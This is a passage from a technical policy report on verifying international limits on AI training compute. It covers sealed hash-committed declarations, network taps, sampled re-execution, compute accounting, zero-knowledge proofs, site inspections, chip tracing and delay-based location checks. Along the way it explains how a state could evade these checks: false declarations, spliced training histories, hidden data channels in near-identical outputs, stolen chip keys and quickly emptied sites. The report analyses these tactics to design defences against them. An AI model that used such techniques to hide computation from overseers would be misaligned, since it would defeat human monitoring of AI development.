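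Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. This is a thousandth of the European threshold, and the 70,000-chip building could reach it in six minutes.

### Sealing a declaration

A state may be willing to put its plans on record but not to show them to a rival. It can use a hash commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The code is computed with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. Anyone who has the text can compute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find a second text that gives the same code.

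SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces codes of 64 characters. If the record is just the digit 1, for one planned run, the code begins 6b86b273, and if it is the digit 2, the code begins d4735e3a. So B could not file the first code and later claim that it had declared two runs. But A could work out such a short record by computing the codes for 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched. B therefore has to add a long random number to the record before computing the code, which makes guessing impractical.

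A sealed declaration of a training run might work like this:

1. In February, B writes: "Site 7, 20,000 chips, March 1 to April 14, at most 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP," followed by a long random number.
2. B computes the code and files it with the technical body, which records the date. Nobody else sees the text.
3. In April, A detects a training signature at site 7 and asks about it.
4. B hands over the text and the random number. A computes the code and compares it with the one B filed in February.

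If the codes match, B wrote the explanation before A raised the question, so A can no longer say that B made it up in response. Confirming that the explanation is true still requires a separate check of the computation.

If nobody asks, B never has to reveal its plans. But A gets no warning, and has to ask to learn that the load in March was expected. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) describes a two-level record that could help. The first level is readable once opened, and contains the code for a second level that holds the sensitive details. B could publish the first level at once, disclosing that site 7 would run at full load in March and April, and keep the number of chips and the size of the run sealed in the second.

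A dishonest state could also file 100 sealed records with different stories and open whichever one suited it. Philippe and colleagues designed a scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites that would prevent this. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over the map. Each point gets exactly one record, either a description of a site or a statement that nothing is there, so a state following this method could not keep two stories for the same place.

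The records form a hash tree. The state computes a code for each record, joins the codes in pairs and computes a code for each pair, and continues until one code is left. With four sites, the tree looks like this:

- code A comes from the records of sites 1 and 2;
- code B comes from the records of sites 3 and 4;
- the top code comes from codes A and B.

The state publishes only the top code. To open site 4 later, it reveals site 4's record, the code for site 3 and code A. Anyone can then recompute the top code and confirm that site 4 was in the original declaration, without learning anything about the other three sites. For North Korea's whole grid, opening one record takes 18 codes.

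This would help with accusations about hidden data centers. A could give B the coordinates of a suspicious building, and B would open the record for that point. If the record described a data center, A would know that B had declared it before A asked. If the record listed nothing there, Philippe and colleagues propose sending inspectors. B would have to reveal only that record, not a list of all its data centers.

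The method also works for repeated declarations. If each quarter's filing includes the code of the previous one, a state cannot change its past filings undetected. The technical body can also issue a new random number that each filing must include, which prevents the state from preparing filings years ahead. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the operator likewise first hands over only the codes for its training records, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments for every step of a run.

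Some sealed records should be opened even if nobody has asked about them. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state limiting its missiles could seal a declaration of its silos and let a public random number generator choose which silos to show to satellites as empty. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly open a few randomly chosen records each quarter. A state that filed false records would then risk having to defend them even if its rival had noticed nothing.

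Hash functions can become insecure over time, as the older function SHA-1 did when researchers found two different documents with the same code. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions so that the seal stays secure as long as one of them does. The United States and China could then each choose a function it trusts.

### What declarations cost

Declarations reveal plans. A vaguer declaration reveals less, but it is also less useful because it can explain more activity than was planned. Suppose B plans a 45-day run at one site. If B declares the site and dates, it can use the declaration to explain 45 days of load at that site. If B says only that the run will happen at one of six sites during a 90-day quarter, it could use the declaration to explain 540 site-days of load, 12 times as many. The four-day window for missile launches is a better compromise, because it leaves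 room for delays but covers little else.

A low threshold can make important notices hard to find among trivial ones. The table shows the maximum number of runs of each size that the 70,000-chip building could complete in a year.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Maximum notices a year from one building |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | About 88,000 |
| 10^25 | 88 |
| 10^26 | 8 |

If the threshold for notice were 10^22 FLOP, a large laboratory's ordinary experiments might produce thousands of notices a year. The parties could ask for quarterly totals for small runs and separate notices only for large ones. The totals would have to show which small runs contributed to the same model, or a violator could hide a large run by splitting it into small ones.

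Large registers will also contain mistakes. If B must list a million chips by serial number four times a year and gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, it will make 4,000 errors a year. An accuser looking for a pretext could announce that B had made 4,000 false statements about its chips. Mistakes about training could be more serious under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization aims at superintelligence. This presumption stops a violator from arguing about its intentions, but it could also catch a laboratory that miscalculated the size of a run.

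The most serious drawback is that a false declaration can hide a violation. If B declares a batch job and trains a forbidden model instead, A sees the load it expected and asks nothing. B could also declare a full load at every site all year, so that nothing would look unusual. To counter this, the agreement could limit how many unusual loads a state may declare and require a report afterward on what actually happened. A state that often declared full loads and then left its chips idle would have to explain why.

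A false declaration is risky for the violator because a detailed description of a nonexistent batch job is written evidence of deception, whereas a state that has declared nothing can later claim a misunderstanding. This risk deters cheating only if inspectors have a good chance of discovering that the job did not exist.

### Making room for mistakes

The parties could protect states that make honest mistakes in their declarations. A correction period would let a state fix its own declaration without penalty, and a materiality threshold would set the size below which an error does not count as a violation.

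The right correction period depends on what the state is correcting. Thirty days may be reasonable for a chip register, but it would be far too long for a training run, because the 70,000-chip building can perform 7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Three days would limit this to about 7 × 10^24. The state should also lose the right to correct an entry without penalty once another party asks about it. Otherwise a violator could leave chips off its register and add them only if someone noticed. Once another party has asked, the state could still correct small errors, but a large one would need an investigation.

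For chips, a fixed materiality threshold is safer than a percentage. With a threshold of 1 percent, a state with two million chips could leave 20,000 undeclared, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. With a threshold of 1,000 chips, the undeclared chips would need about eight years. Baker and colleagues note that two small violations of different kinds, such as using some hidden chips and misusing some declared ones, can add up to a large one. They suggest setting the threshold for each kind at half the total that the parties could tolerate.

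Small errors can also be suspicious as a group even when no single one is. Honest clerks should overstate the number of chips about as often as they understate it, so the chance that ten independent honest errors would all be understatements is 1 in 1,024. The parties could agree to investigate such a pattern even when every error is below the threshold. They would first have to rule out an innocent common cause, such as software that counts a server with eight chips as one chip.

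## Proving what a data center computed without revealing secrets

A state that declared its computing in advance may still have to prove that the declaration was true. Suppose state A accuses state B of secretly training a model in a 100-megawatt building that B declared as a site for commercial inference. B replies that its 70,000 chips there spent the 90 days in question serving customers. B could prove this by opening its records, but they contain its companies' models and their customers' conversations.

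Researchers have designed ways to check such records without showing them to the accuser. The designs by Baker and colleagues and by Cankaya are the most detailed, though no one appears to have built a complete system. B's proof would have five steps:

1. While the chips work, the operator records what they do and gives the verifier hash commitments to the records.
2. After A makes its charge, the verifier picks some of the records at random.
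3. A computer that both sides have secured repeats the computation in those records, which is called re-execution.
4. The computer reports only whether the records passed.
5. The operator shows that the recorded work used up nearly all the capacity of its chips, which is called compute accounting.

### Recording the work as it happens

B has to commit to its records before it is accused, because it could otherwise invent them afterward. For inference, a record would contain the prompts, the answers, the model version and the software settings. For training, it would contain the code, the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during the run.

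B could still commit to false records, or leave some out. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, would give the verifier independent evidence. In Cankaya's design, taps on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic and send the verifier only those hashes. B keeps the traffic, with a list of which parts belong to which job. If the verifier later asks for a piece of traffic and B can't produce data that matches the hash, B fails the check outright.

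B may fear that the tap will leak its secrets, and A may fear that B has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. A splitter made of fused glass fibers gives B a copy of everything the tap sends out, so B can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. The timing of the signals could also carry a message, so B's own equipment sends them on at a fixed pace. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that B hasn't changed them. Both sides then need to inspect only simple optical parts.

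Taps could make a large training run hard to hide even if B kept false records. Cankaya suggests that for inference, each group could be as small as a few hundred chips. If a group of 300 chips produces 2,000 tokens per chip per second and sends about 200 bytes for each token, it sends its customers 120 megabytes per second. If B trained a model with 100 billion parameters across many groups, each group would have to share its results after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange would be 200 gigabytes, as much as the group sends its customers in 28 minutes. B could compress the exchanges or make them less often, but it would still have to explain the extra traffic. B could avoid the exchanges by training on a single group, but 300 chips would need about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

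The tap is meant to stop the results of secret computation inside a group from getting out unnoticed. It can't prevent the computation itself, and it fails if the results can leave another way, such as over a hidden radio or on a drive in an employee's pocket. Guards and sensors would have to watch for those.

Nobody has demonstrated the tap in hardware. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that perform parts of the job at full speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the computation, but Baker and colleagues consider them very hard to install because the connections are proprietary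 and often built into the same package as the chip.

### How many records to check

The verifier can't repeat 90 days of work by 70,000 chips, but it doesn't have to. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1 percent and n = 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If all 300 checks are clean, the verifier can exclude a false share of 1 percent or more with about 95 percent confidence, meaning that the checks would have caught a violation of that size about 95 times out of 100. This doesn't mean that B is innocent with a probability of 95 percent, because that probability also depends on how likely B was to cheat before the checks.

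One percent of a large building's work is still a lot of computation. B's building can perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so 300 clean checks could still miss about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Clean checks | Largest false share left (95 percent confidence) | Computation this could hide in B's building (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 2.95 percent | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 0.99 percent | 2.2 × 10^24 |
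| 1,000 | 0.30 percent | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 percent | 2.2 × 10^23 |

The number of checks B needs depends on the rule. If the agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take up at least 45 percent of the data center's work, and five clean checks would be enough. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a forbidden run could take up less than half a percent of the work, and B would need about 660 clean checks.

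The formula works only if each record stands for the same amount of computation. If ten huge records among B's million covered all the forbidden work, 300 random checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of picking one. The verifier should therefore pick chip-hours at random and check the record that covers each of them. The verifier must also be able to recognize false records. If it recognized only half of them, 300 checks would detect a false share of 1 percent only 78 percent of the time.

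Neither side should choose the records alone. B would avoid the false ones, and A might pick the records of a laboratory it wanted to spy on. The "coin flip" that Cankaya and colleagues describe for another part of their design would work here too. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them into one that neither side could have predicted.

### Repeating the work behind closed doors

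The re-execution needs a computer that A trusts to give the right answer and B trusts to keep its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply and operate the chips while the accused state controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. In Cankaya's version, at least three small clusters sit in a sealed area inside B's own data center. B, the verifier and a third party each trust one of them. Every cluster receives the same records and repeats the same work, and no result leaves the area unless the clusters' results match.

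Cankaya uses several computers because he doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A simple computer that a state built itself would be too slow to run a large AI model, so Cankaya would have it supervise ordinary AI chips. These chips would receive the inputs but not the result that B claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not fake a match by copying that result.

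If the records pass, the verifier learns only that they passed. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar equipment, which measures the radiation from a warhead and shows only whether the warhead passed. A dishonest verifier could still extract a little information. For example, it could program its computer to fail if B's model had more than a trillion parameters. The failure would look like an ordinary fault but would tell the verifier that the model was that large. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

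Checking training takes more work than checking a single answer, but it is manageable. If the model fit in their memory, 64 chips could repeat a training step that kept 10,000 similar chips busy for one second in about two and a half minutes, or 300 such steps in 13 hours. The verifier can also repeat only part of a step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, which divides a model's layers into blocks and commits to the values that pass between them. A customer can then choose a few blocks and steps of a fine-tuning run to repeat. AFTUNE repeats them in a protected area of a commercial processor, though, so its users have to trust the manufacturer. A company checking its cloud provider may accept that, but the United States and China would probably not trust each other's processors.

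A match doesn't always prove that the work happened as described. Baker and colleagues describe training code that secretly ignores the calculation and loads finished parameters hidden in the data. Rerunning this code would produce the recorded result every time. An operator could also join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Nearly every piece would pass, and a random sample would rarely include a point where two runs were joined. The verifier would therefore need a way to check for all such points that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters.

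Other checks make a training history harder to fake. The parties can require the model's starting values and the order of its training data to be verifiably random, which prevents an operator from arranging the data to reach a planned result. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tested these defenses in only a few experiments, and a fixed random order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own data during training.

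B says that it ran inference, which is simpler to check but open to fraud. B could generate answers with a small model, claim that a large one wrote them, and use the saved computation for training. Checking some of the intermediate values that the large model should have calculated for each answer would make this much harder.

### Accounting for the capacity

So far, B has shown that its records are true. It also has to show that they are complete, and the taps give only part of that assurance, since they don't record what the chips do between messages. Compute accounting compares the work in the records with the work that the chips could have done:

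chip-hours accounted for = operations in the records ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × share of that speed achieved).

Over 90 days, meters on B's servers show that the chips were active for 151 million chip-hours. Each can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If B's records contain 2.0 × 10^26 operations and the chips achieved 40 percent of their maximum speed, the records account for

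2.0 × 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.40) ≈ 139 million chip-hours.

The other 12 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is eight times the amount that 300 clean checks can't rule out, so better accounting would help B more than further checks. B could still clear itself of a charge of training with 10^26 FLOP, because these chip-hours are too few for a run that size, but it couldn't disprove a charge of training above 10^25 FLOP.

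The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 40 percent. Baker and colleagues note that chips may run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of their maximum speed, depending on the work and the software. Suppose B served customers at 20 percent and the verifier assumed 40. B's honest records would then seem to account for only half of the chip-hours, and the other half would seem to allow 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. If the verifier assumed too low a speed, a violator could finish its declared work early and train in the remaining time.

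The verifier could narrow this down by timing the sampled jobs on chips of the same type. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could help an inefficient operator run faster, perhaps for a fee, since the operator would save on power. They would have the verifier check for padding too, because B could fill the gap by claiming to have run the same job three times.

Power meters are most useful for showing when the chips were active. Even for a known type of chip, their readings put only loose limits on how many operations it performed. The pattern of the power draw may help more, because a verifier could count the hours in which that pattern matched recordings of declared work, like those Kimpson made. But an operator might find a way to do the same work in less time without changing the pattern. Either way, the parties must make sure that B has no hidden cables or unmetered generators.

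Cankaya proposes checking chips that B says are idle by filling their memory with random data and asking for unpredictable pieces of it back. A chip with a full memory has no room for a model. Filling the fast memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The verifier would also have to detect whether another server was storing the data, and using another server would delay the answer by only one or two millionths of a second. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier could do this.

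### Zero-knowledge proofs

B may refuse to put its models into any computer that the verifier has touched. B could instead use its own machines to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which the verifier would check on a different machine. The proof is data that lets the verifier confirm that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private numbers that went into it.

Producing such proofs takes far more computation than the original work. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. This may still be practical because the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of the work, and a hundred such chips could produce 300 proofs in about 40 minutes. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as long.

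A recent test with a larger model was much slower. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a cryptographic proof of one inference with Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The proof took about 13.9 hours to produce and 46 seconds to check. Most of the 13.9 hours went into the calculation itself, which used whole numbers. To save work, the system divided the calculation into 163 parts and proved only five. A random choice of five parts would include a single false one about 3 percent of the time.

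Both tests covered inference. The proofs also require whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded decimals, so a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one B's chips performed. Most proof systems also reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers, which a company may want to keep secret. And a correct proof about one job covers only that job, so B would still need taps or accounting to show that it hadn't left out others.

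| Means | What it can show | What the parties have to trust | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Which data entered and left | That there is no other way out | A demonstration in hardware |
| Power meter | When chips were active | That no power bypasses the meter | A reliable conversion from power to operations |
| Secured computer | Whether sampled records are true | Each side's own processors, and the seal around the room | A tested full system |
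| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether sampled records are true | The mathematics and the software | Proofs that match real chips' rounding |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers ordinary inspection visits ready for use, but it cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

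### When the same computation gives different results

Re-execution is simplest if the same computation always gives the same result. AI chips often seem to give different results for the same computation because they round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A chip splits a long sum into parts, and the split may change with the software or the number of requests.

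Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences are mostly predictable. He ran several language models with ordinary software and recorded the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the chips shared the work and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). When all of these were the same, the results were identical to the last bit. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so an operator has to log just one extra number for each pass through the model. The exception was some software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

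He also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. A verifier who used it might not need the same chips as the accused. The program may be practical only for small samples, since an expert told Baker and colleagues that this kind of imitation can take about 10,000 times as much computation.

The operator could also change how it runs the model. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that keeps the shape of each batch fixed. In tests with five models on three kinds of hardware, a request got exactly the same answer regardless of which other requests the chip was processing with it.

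Without such care, an honest operator's records can fail verification. In *Seal, Then Sample*, four of 20 repeated inferences on a graphics chip produced different text from the first run. If the verifier treated every difference as evidence of a false record, an honest operator with the same mismatch rate would fail about 60 of 300 checks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a long list of what to record to repeat a run exactly, including the driver version and the order of requests, but warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee an exact repeat.

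Training is harder to verify. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that repeating a training run does not give identical results, so a mismatch between hashes "proves nothing". That is probably true of the way most companies train now, but Baker and colleagues point out that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. An agreement could require repeatability for large declared runs, though this might slow them down on some chips. For older runs, the verifier would have to accept results that are close but not identical.

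If close results are accepted, B can send a hidden message by choosing among slightly different answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token even with good checks. At a site with 200,000 chips all generating answers at full speed, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact repetition would close this channel, so the parties have a strong reason to insist on it where they can.

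### A fault or a fraud

If one of the 300 checks fails, a random hardware error is an unlikely cause. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, there would be fewer than five in B's 90 days, and a sample of 300 chip-hours would almost never include one. A software bug, a wrong setting in the record, or fraud is more likely.

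The verifier can start by repeating the check on another computer. If it now passes, the first computer was probably at fault. If it fails again, the rounding in the result may show why. For example, if the record lists a batch of 16 requests but the rounding exactly matches a batch of 17, B's chips processed a request that is missing from the records. A logging bug may have dropped it, or B may have been hiding work. The verifier can look for the same discrepancy in other records.

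The parties should expect some innocent failures and allow for them. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, a rule that allows no failures in 300 checks would wrongly condemn about 26 percent of honest operators. If the parties instead allowed two failures in about 630 checks, they would still have about a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified 1 percent of its records, but would wrongly condemn only about 3 percent of honest operators. Trials before the agreement takes effect could show how often honest records fail. The parties would also have to settle beforehand who decides what a mismatch means.

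B could also use breakdowns as an excuse for missing records. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which gives about 3,000 failures in B's building over the 90 days. If each failure destroyed one chip-hour of records, B would lose 0.002 percent of the total. If B said that breakdowns had destroyed 1 percent, it would be claiming 500 times that loss.

### Missing records and secret work

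If nobody recorded the work at the time, re-execution can't do much to clear an innocent state. B could collect its customers' old prompts and answers and show that its model produces those answers. But a guilty state could create records that pass every test by running the same prompts later on other chips. Evidence held by others, such as invoices and customers' own copies of their conversations, would be more convincing, but it would be unlikely to cover 151 million chip-hours. B could let the verifier install taps and meters now, but that would clear only its future work and leave the old charge unresolved.

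An agreement should therefore require operators to keep records from the start, and to keep them long enough to answer later accusations. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of inference. But hospitals and banks may object to an AI company keeping their prompts at all, and some AI companies now offer to delete them immediately. Customers could store their own records, or the operator could keep them in the customer's country. Baker and colleagues also suggest deleting everything after a few days, but then B couldn't answer a charge about the previous spring. Their idea of a blind sample seems better. Soon after the work was done, the verifier would pick a few hashes, and B would have to keep the matching records but could delete the rest.

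A state is most likely to refuse checks on its military work. The secured computer would treat a military prompt like any other, but an army may not accept even a small risk that the verifier's equipment leaks something about it. The parties could instead exempt a fixed number of chips, kept physically apart from the others. An exemption for 2,000 chips would be fairly safe under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which the chips would need about four years to reach, but they could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues mention another possibility, which is to lock chips into small groups that can run a finished model but are impractical for training. Under either arrangement, B couldn't respond to an accusation from A by calling the whole building military.

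### Why the proof covers only known machines

Every step depends on the verifier knowing where the chips are. The verifier can tap only the cables it has found and meter only the servers it has counted, and it samples only those machines' records. If B passed 3,000 checks and accounted for every chip-hour in the building, it would have shown that it trained no forbidden model there. But it could still have trained one on 20,000 chips elsewhere, and the building's records would not show it.

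Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task with its own methods, such as tracking chips from the factory and protecting whistleblowers. So even after B has cleared its building, A can still claim that the training happened at a hidden site. But A needs new evidence for that claim, because the power readings from B's building do not support it.

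## Clearing a suspected site or shipment

State A may also claim that state B has hidden machines. To refute the general claim, B would have to show that no building in the country contains a forbidden cluster of chips, and A could always ask about another building.

Chip ownership records and satellites could both miss enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP within a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Even if investigators found the owners of 99 percent of the rest, 45,000 chips would remain untraced. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site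 just below that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

The problem would shrink if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement, which become less useful as they age.

B can answer a narrower charge.

| What A claims | What would refute it |
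|---|---|
| B has a hidden data center | Nothing B can do |
| B has one at these coordinates | A visit that finds too little power, cooling or space |
| B trained a model there in March | A visit, plus records of power and equipment from March |
| 5,000 chips sold to a company in B are missing | Finding the chips, or proof of their resale or destruction |

An agreement could therefore require A to name a place, a period or a batch of chips before B has to respond. This would sometimes protect a violator, because A may have good intelligence that a secret site exists but not know where it is. A whistleblower could reveal the location, but small sites employ few people who might come forward.

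### Visiting a suspected building

Once A has named a building, B can offer managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's existing managed access rules, a host may cover equipment and log off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it covered is unrelated to the alleged violation.

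Suppose A says that a warehouse in B hides 10,000 chips, which trained a forbidden model there in about ten months. Inspectors can test this without looking at a single file, because the building limits how many chips it could run:

most chips possible = the smallest of (power supply ÷ power per chip), (cooling capacity ÷ heat per chip) and (rack spaces × chips per rack).

Suppose the inspectors find a 12-megawatt power connection, cooling equipment that can remove 4 megawatts of heat, and space for 60 racks of 32 chips. The power could run about 8,000 H100s and the equipment could cool about 3,300, but the racks could hold only 1,920, which would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips fit more tightly into a rack, so cooling would become the limit, at about 1,900 chips. Those would need about 20 months, or ten if they used 8-bit numbers. B's answer is therefore strong against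 a charge involving older chips but not against one involving the newest, for which the inspectors would have to look for other evidence.

Cabling could provide some evidence of what a suspected site is used for. Chips that train a model together need fast connections between racks, while a Bitcoin mine of the same size needs hardly any. Inspectors can also count the chips and compare them with the paperwork. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that before the visit the company submit an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs, and name everyone who will accompany the inspectors. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Video calls are cheaper than visits, but the site's operator might stage the scene or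 generate the video with AI.

The host should be free to cover screens, customers' names and server design details, and to keep inspectors away from stored models and data. It could also close a whole room if inspectors can examine the cables and pipes that enter it. A room with a power supply of at most 100 kilowatts can run only about 70 chips. Inspectors should rely on the supply's rating rather than a meter reading, since the host could switch chips off before the meter is read, and they should check for batteries and generators inside.

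Some hosts will refuse anyway. Suppose A reasonably puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent, and that 90 percent of violators would refuse a visit but so would 20 percent of innocent states, because they fear spying. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation to

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33 percent.

If managed access protected secrets well enough that only 2 percent of innocent states refused, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt to 83 percent. Better protection for the host makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, but about one refusal in six would still come from an innocent state. Punishing the refusal as a breach of the duty to admit inspectors, while leaving the original charge open, would be fairer than treating it as proof of forbidden training.

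### How fast the hardware could disappear

B could also agree to a visit and empty the building before inspectors arrive. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, each weighing roughly 130 kilograms. If a crew needs half an hour to disconnect and load one server, 20 crews could clear the building in about 31 hours. The same crews could remove 500 chips in less than two hours. A week's notice would therefore make inspections nearly useless for finding chips, unless inspectors or cameras could watch the exits from the day of the request. Satellites might also detect the trucks taking the servers away.

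The building is harder to clear. Removing transformers and large cooling units takes cranes and probably weeks, and leaves concrete bases, pipes and cut cables behind. The power company will have connection and billing records. These traces can show that the site once had enough power and cooling for 10,000 chips, but a closed Bitcoin mine would leave many of the same traces. Trays full of high-speed fiber would be harder to explain as part of a Bitcoin mine. None of this evidence would show whether the missing chips had trained a model or served customers.

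### Tracing a batch of chips

When the charge is that chips have gone missing, inspectors can start from the manufacturer's serial numbers and calculate

missing chips = delivered − in racks or storage − resold − scrapped − away for repair.

A company that received 10,000 chips and can show 9,400 in its racks, 350 resold, 150 scrapped and 60 away for repair is missing 40. Forty chips are too few to matter under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Without records of resale and scrap, the company would appear to have lost 540.

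This could easily happen to an honest company today. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it still has, and that the general record-keeping rules do not cover inventories. Only a special class of approved data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A treaty could extend that duty to everyone who owns controlled chips.

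Chips are hardest to trace after resale. Nvidia sells through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Documents can be forged at any step. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors obtain several years of sales records from chip and server makers and spot-check them. The buyer of a resold chip should also have to confirm that it arrived, because otherwise a smuggler could list every missing chip as sold to a company that no longer exists.

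Inspectors can detect missing chips efficiently by checking a random sample. If 500 of 10,000 chips are gone, inspectors who ask to see 60 random serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. They should also test that each chip they see works. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests, which require the operator to send back particular chips at short notice. They rate the method as highly effective, though nobody uses it for export controls yet. A smuggler would struggle to get a chip back from another country in time, but an honest operator might also miss the deadline if the chip was in use or broken.

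### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and they have to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

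Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away and cannot be in China, which would clear the operator. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away, far enough to be on the Chinese island of Hainan. But a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay, so a slow reply proves very little, even if an accuser cites it to claim that the chip "could be in China."

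The method works best far from the border in question. To avoid false alarms, the verifier has to accept the slowest reply that a chip that hasn't been moved might give, and *5G CATS* (2026) notes that every millisecond of slack lets a violator hide the chip about 100 kilometers farther away. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so two milliseconds of slack could be enough to hide a move across the border. *5G CATS* proposes a tighter check over mobile networks that rejected every attempt to hide a chip behind 300 kilometers of fiber, but only in simulation. Permanently disabling a chip after one failed check would also have disabled chips that hadn't been moved, so the paper proposes suspending a chip until it passes again.

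*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test with real measurements in which signal delays ruled out nine of 11 false locations for a rented chip and accepted the true one. One of the 169 servers used for measuring was registered in the wrong place. The software detected the error and excluded that server, but a verifier using only two or three servers might have concluded that the chip's claimed location was false.

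The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key, and a server in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. This method recognized up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

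*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) estimates that a software system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so cost is not the main obstacle. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found such checks more cost-effective than physical inspections but recommends adding a small number of inspections. Inspections would still be needed for chips in transit or in a warehouse, which cannot respond to a check while they are switched off. Older chips may lack a secure key. Scher and Thiergart expect that a separate security device for them would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, and installers would have to find the chips first.

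### Nvidia's software and the American bill

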